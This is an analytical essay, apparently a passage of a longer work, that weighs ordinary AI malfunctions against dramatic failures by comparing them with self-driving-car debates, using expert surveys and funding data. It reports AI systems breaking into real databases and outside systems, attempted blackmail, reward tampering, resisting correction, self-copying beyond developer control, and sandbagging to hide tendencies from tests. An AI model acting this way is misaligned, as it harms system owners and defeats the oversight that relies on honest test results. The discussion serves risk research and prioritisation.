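*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest AI counterpart to the distraction argument. It criticises the "functionality assumption", an unspoken belief that deployed AI systems work. People who hold this belief debate whether a system is fair or has the right goals without asking whether it does its job. Michigan's algorithm for detecting unemployment fraud, MIDAS, falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

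Raji and colleagues went through a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They developed four categories from these cases: impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from someone's appearance; engineering failures; failures that emerge after release; and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. The cases show that malfunctions are common and varied, but not what share of all harm from AI malfunctions cause, because Raji and colleagues selected only cases in which something had malfunctioned.

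"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent extremely premature, because AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. This was reasonable in 2022, but it is much less convincing now that Claude Mythos 5 has broken into a real company's database during a test. The argument also treats competence as a single quality. Mythos 5 was dangerous because it was good at breaking into systems but bad at judging whether they were real.

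In her *New York Times* column *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, Angwin (2023) argued that distant disaster scenarios were distracting many regulators from the harm self-driving cars were already doing. She quoted the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who called such scenarios a tactic "to make people chase an infinite amount of risks". Angwin's example was the British government, which was about to hold a summit on AI safety. The summit shows what ministers were paying attention to, but not that any official stopped working on cars, and Britain has since drafted detailed safety principles for self-driving cars. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that stories about extinction make the public worry less about present harms.

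A count of research papers gives some idea of whether dramatic scenarios have crowded out ordinary safety work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened 2,783 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* and kept 383 that dealt with AI safety. The largest group concerned noisy data and unusual inputs, followed by a lack of monitoring. The smallest covered what they call undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, along with arguments about superintelligence.

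Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. They worry that equating the two drives away researchers, misleads the public, and makes sceptics resist safety measures. Their count of papers supports this conclusion, but it is also evidence against the idea that dramatic scenarios displaced work on reliability, since most of the papers were about reliability. The technical literature on cars was likewise much larger than the literature on dilemmas.

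The count probably overstates the difference, though. The search picked up machine-learning papers that used words beginning with "robust", which would bring in a lot of work on noisy data. It left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment research appears, and it ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used another category, "lack of control enforcement", for papers on agents whose goals conflict with human preferences, so the smallest category doesn't contain all the work on wrong goals.

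Missy Cummings, an engineer who was a senior safety adviser at NHTSA, draws five lessons for AI from self-driving cars in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

1. Automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors.
2. Failures are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no obvious reason.
3. Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
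4. Maintaining a system matters as much as building it.
5. Failures affect the wider system. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's operations centre.

In the slides for *Deploying AI*, Cummings applies these lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". Some of them fit the dramatic incidents as well as the ordinary ones. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Mythos 5 similarly kept assuming that its target was simulated, despite good evidence that it was real. But Cummings's contrast between a language model that produces nonsense and a car that can kill is out of date, because language models now act as agents.

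Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, also warns against accepting an impressive demonstration in place of testing. The same warning applies to demonstrations of misbehaviour, such as a single transcript of attempted blackmail.

### How far the comparison with trolley cases goes

Someone who puts dramatic failures first could accept most of this but reply that companies already have commercial reasons to fix visible errors, that some failures would be impossible to correct afterwards, and that a system with wrong goals might hide those goals. Defenders of trolley cases could have made the first point, since carmakers already had good reasons to improve their sensors, but not the other two.

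The worst harm is also much larger. In a trolley case, a busload of people might die, but some AI researchers worry that AI could kill millions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks over five years in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17% if nobody adds further safeguards, and 9% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

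Those percentages can't go straight into the formula, because the survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. At the US government's figure of $9.4 million for preventing a death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,600 deaths, or about 1% of a million. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse event, such as one that kills 800 million people.

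The experts also put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk on the list, even with precautions. One of those risks was a lack of capability or robustness, which is a competence failure. If they are right, an AI system could cause vast harm without having a wrong goal. But each expert had to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, which may have encouraged them to give the worst level a few points for every risk.

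Trolley cases would at least allow people to learn from small accidents. A car that chose badly might kill one or two people, and investigators could study the crash and lawmakers could change the rule. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites lessons from crash investigations as one reason flying has become so much safer. Anthropic's four break-ins fit this pattern, because they did limited harm and led the company to build a better test.

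If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, people might not get a second chance. The researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated preventing such copying 4 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. The comparison with trolley cases therefore holds for AI failures that first appear on a small scale, but not for any that appear only when a system is powerful enough to make the damage permanent. Because nobody knows how many failures would be of the second kind, it is valuable to predict what larger models will be able to do. Respondents to the same survey ranked this research area highest, although one worried that it could also help people build more dangerous systems.

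Ordinary product work can prevent many trolley cases. As Chatham and Templeton argued, a car with good brakes that slows down in time will rarely have to choose whom to hit. Product work can also help with wrong goals, such as by repairing badly built training tasks. But it can make things worse, as when Anthropic released a more usable Mythos 5 without the exercises in accepting that a task was impossible. O'Brien and colleagues add that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. Companies may therefore not look hard enough for hidden abilities, although some do look.

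Companies also fix visible errors less reliably than the commercial argument implies. A company that sells an unreliable coding agent will lose customers. But the people MIDAS flagged for fraud weren't its customers, and Elaine Herzberg wasn't Uber's passenger. Even an obvious failure can go unrepaired for years when it mostly hurts someone other than the buyer. A funder looking for neglected problems might do better to ask who bears the harm than whether the failure is ordinary or dramatic.

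Concealment is where the comparison is weakest. A trolley case might go unrecorded, but nothing in the car would be working to hide it. An AI model, however, may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has some harmful tendency. If a test would reveal the tendency 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to

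(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1%.

If the model would hide the tendency four times out of five, a clean result reduces the chance only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8%.

Repeating a test helps catch erratic errors but does much less to expose a model that hides the same thing every time. A good test record is therefore stronger evidence that a car will stop for pedestrians than that a model has the right goals.

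Taken too far, this argument can't be refuted, because someone could explain every clean result as concealment. Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggested ways to keep it testable, such as exercises between attacking and defending teams, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. If investigators can't find a planted flaw, their failure to find one in an ordinary model is weak evidence that it has none. Another concern was that unsuspected abilities would be harder to detect than those researchers already know to look for.

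### How experts and funders set priorities

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for some of the risks.

| Risk | With no further safeguards | With cost-effective precautions |
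|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in areas they knew, whereas everyone could choose any three concerns. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do.

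Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would develop dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that might kill millions of people. But a purely financial loss of over $100 billion would also have counted as a catastrophe, so the article made the result sound more dramatic than it was, much as coverage of self-driving cars favoured the most dramatic crashes.

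The survey measured how severe each risk was but did not ask how tractable it was. The drop between the two columns does not reliably show tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a higher number also has more room to fall. They cite the international risk management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In the hospital example, following this advice would mean spending two-thirds of the money on the catastrophe, however much other funders were already spending on it.

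O'Brien and colleagues did ask about tractability. Between December 2024 and March 2025, their respondents rated 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25. Neglectedness needs no separate rating here, because the effect of an extra $10 million depends on what others have already spent.

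| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being in a test, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

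Dramatic dangers dominate this list, but the survey's definition of severe harm made that likely. It required more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage, so a case like MIDAS would probably not have counted. A five-point scale also can't show that one harm is a thousand times as large as another. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part, and only three of them rated the importance of the top area.

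Other documents are less specific. In a survey published as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. But the 2021 definition of safety covered both robustness and following the operator's intentions, so the answers don't show which of the two respondents wanted to prioritize. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planners included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, covers both building reliable systems and monitoring them. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither it nor the International AI Safety Report ranks research directions.

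Information about money is even less complete. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave grants worth $25 million for testing agents on consequential real-world tasks. In 2025 it also invited proposals for $40 million of research in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. At least one large funder was therefore paying for work on both competence and concealment. There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of all AI safety spending by topic, and without one, nobody can fill in R for most of the problems being compared.

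Expert opinion also goes out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* explains that the survey closed just before the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into outside systems. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that many respondents had already revised their predictions in the previous few months. Saeri and colleagues had finished collecting answers from their own experts months earlier.

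Some work, such as research on monitoring AI agents, is worth funding whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 0.001%. A monitor that checks an agent's actions could catch both a mistaken payment and an attempted break-in. Monitoring came fourth in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and nine people rated it, more than rated any other area in the top five. In one example of such research, Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it no longer had access to the model's reasoning.
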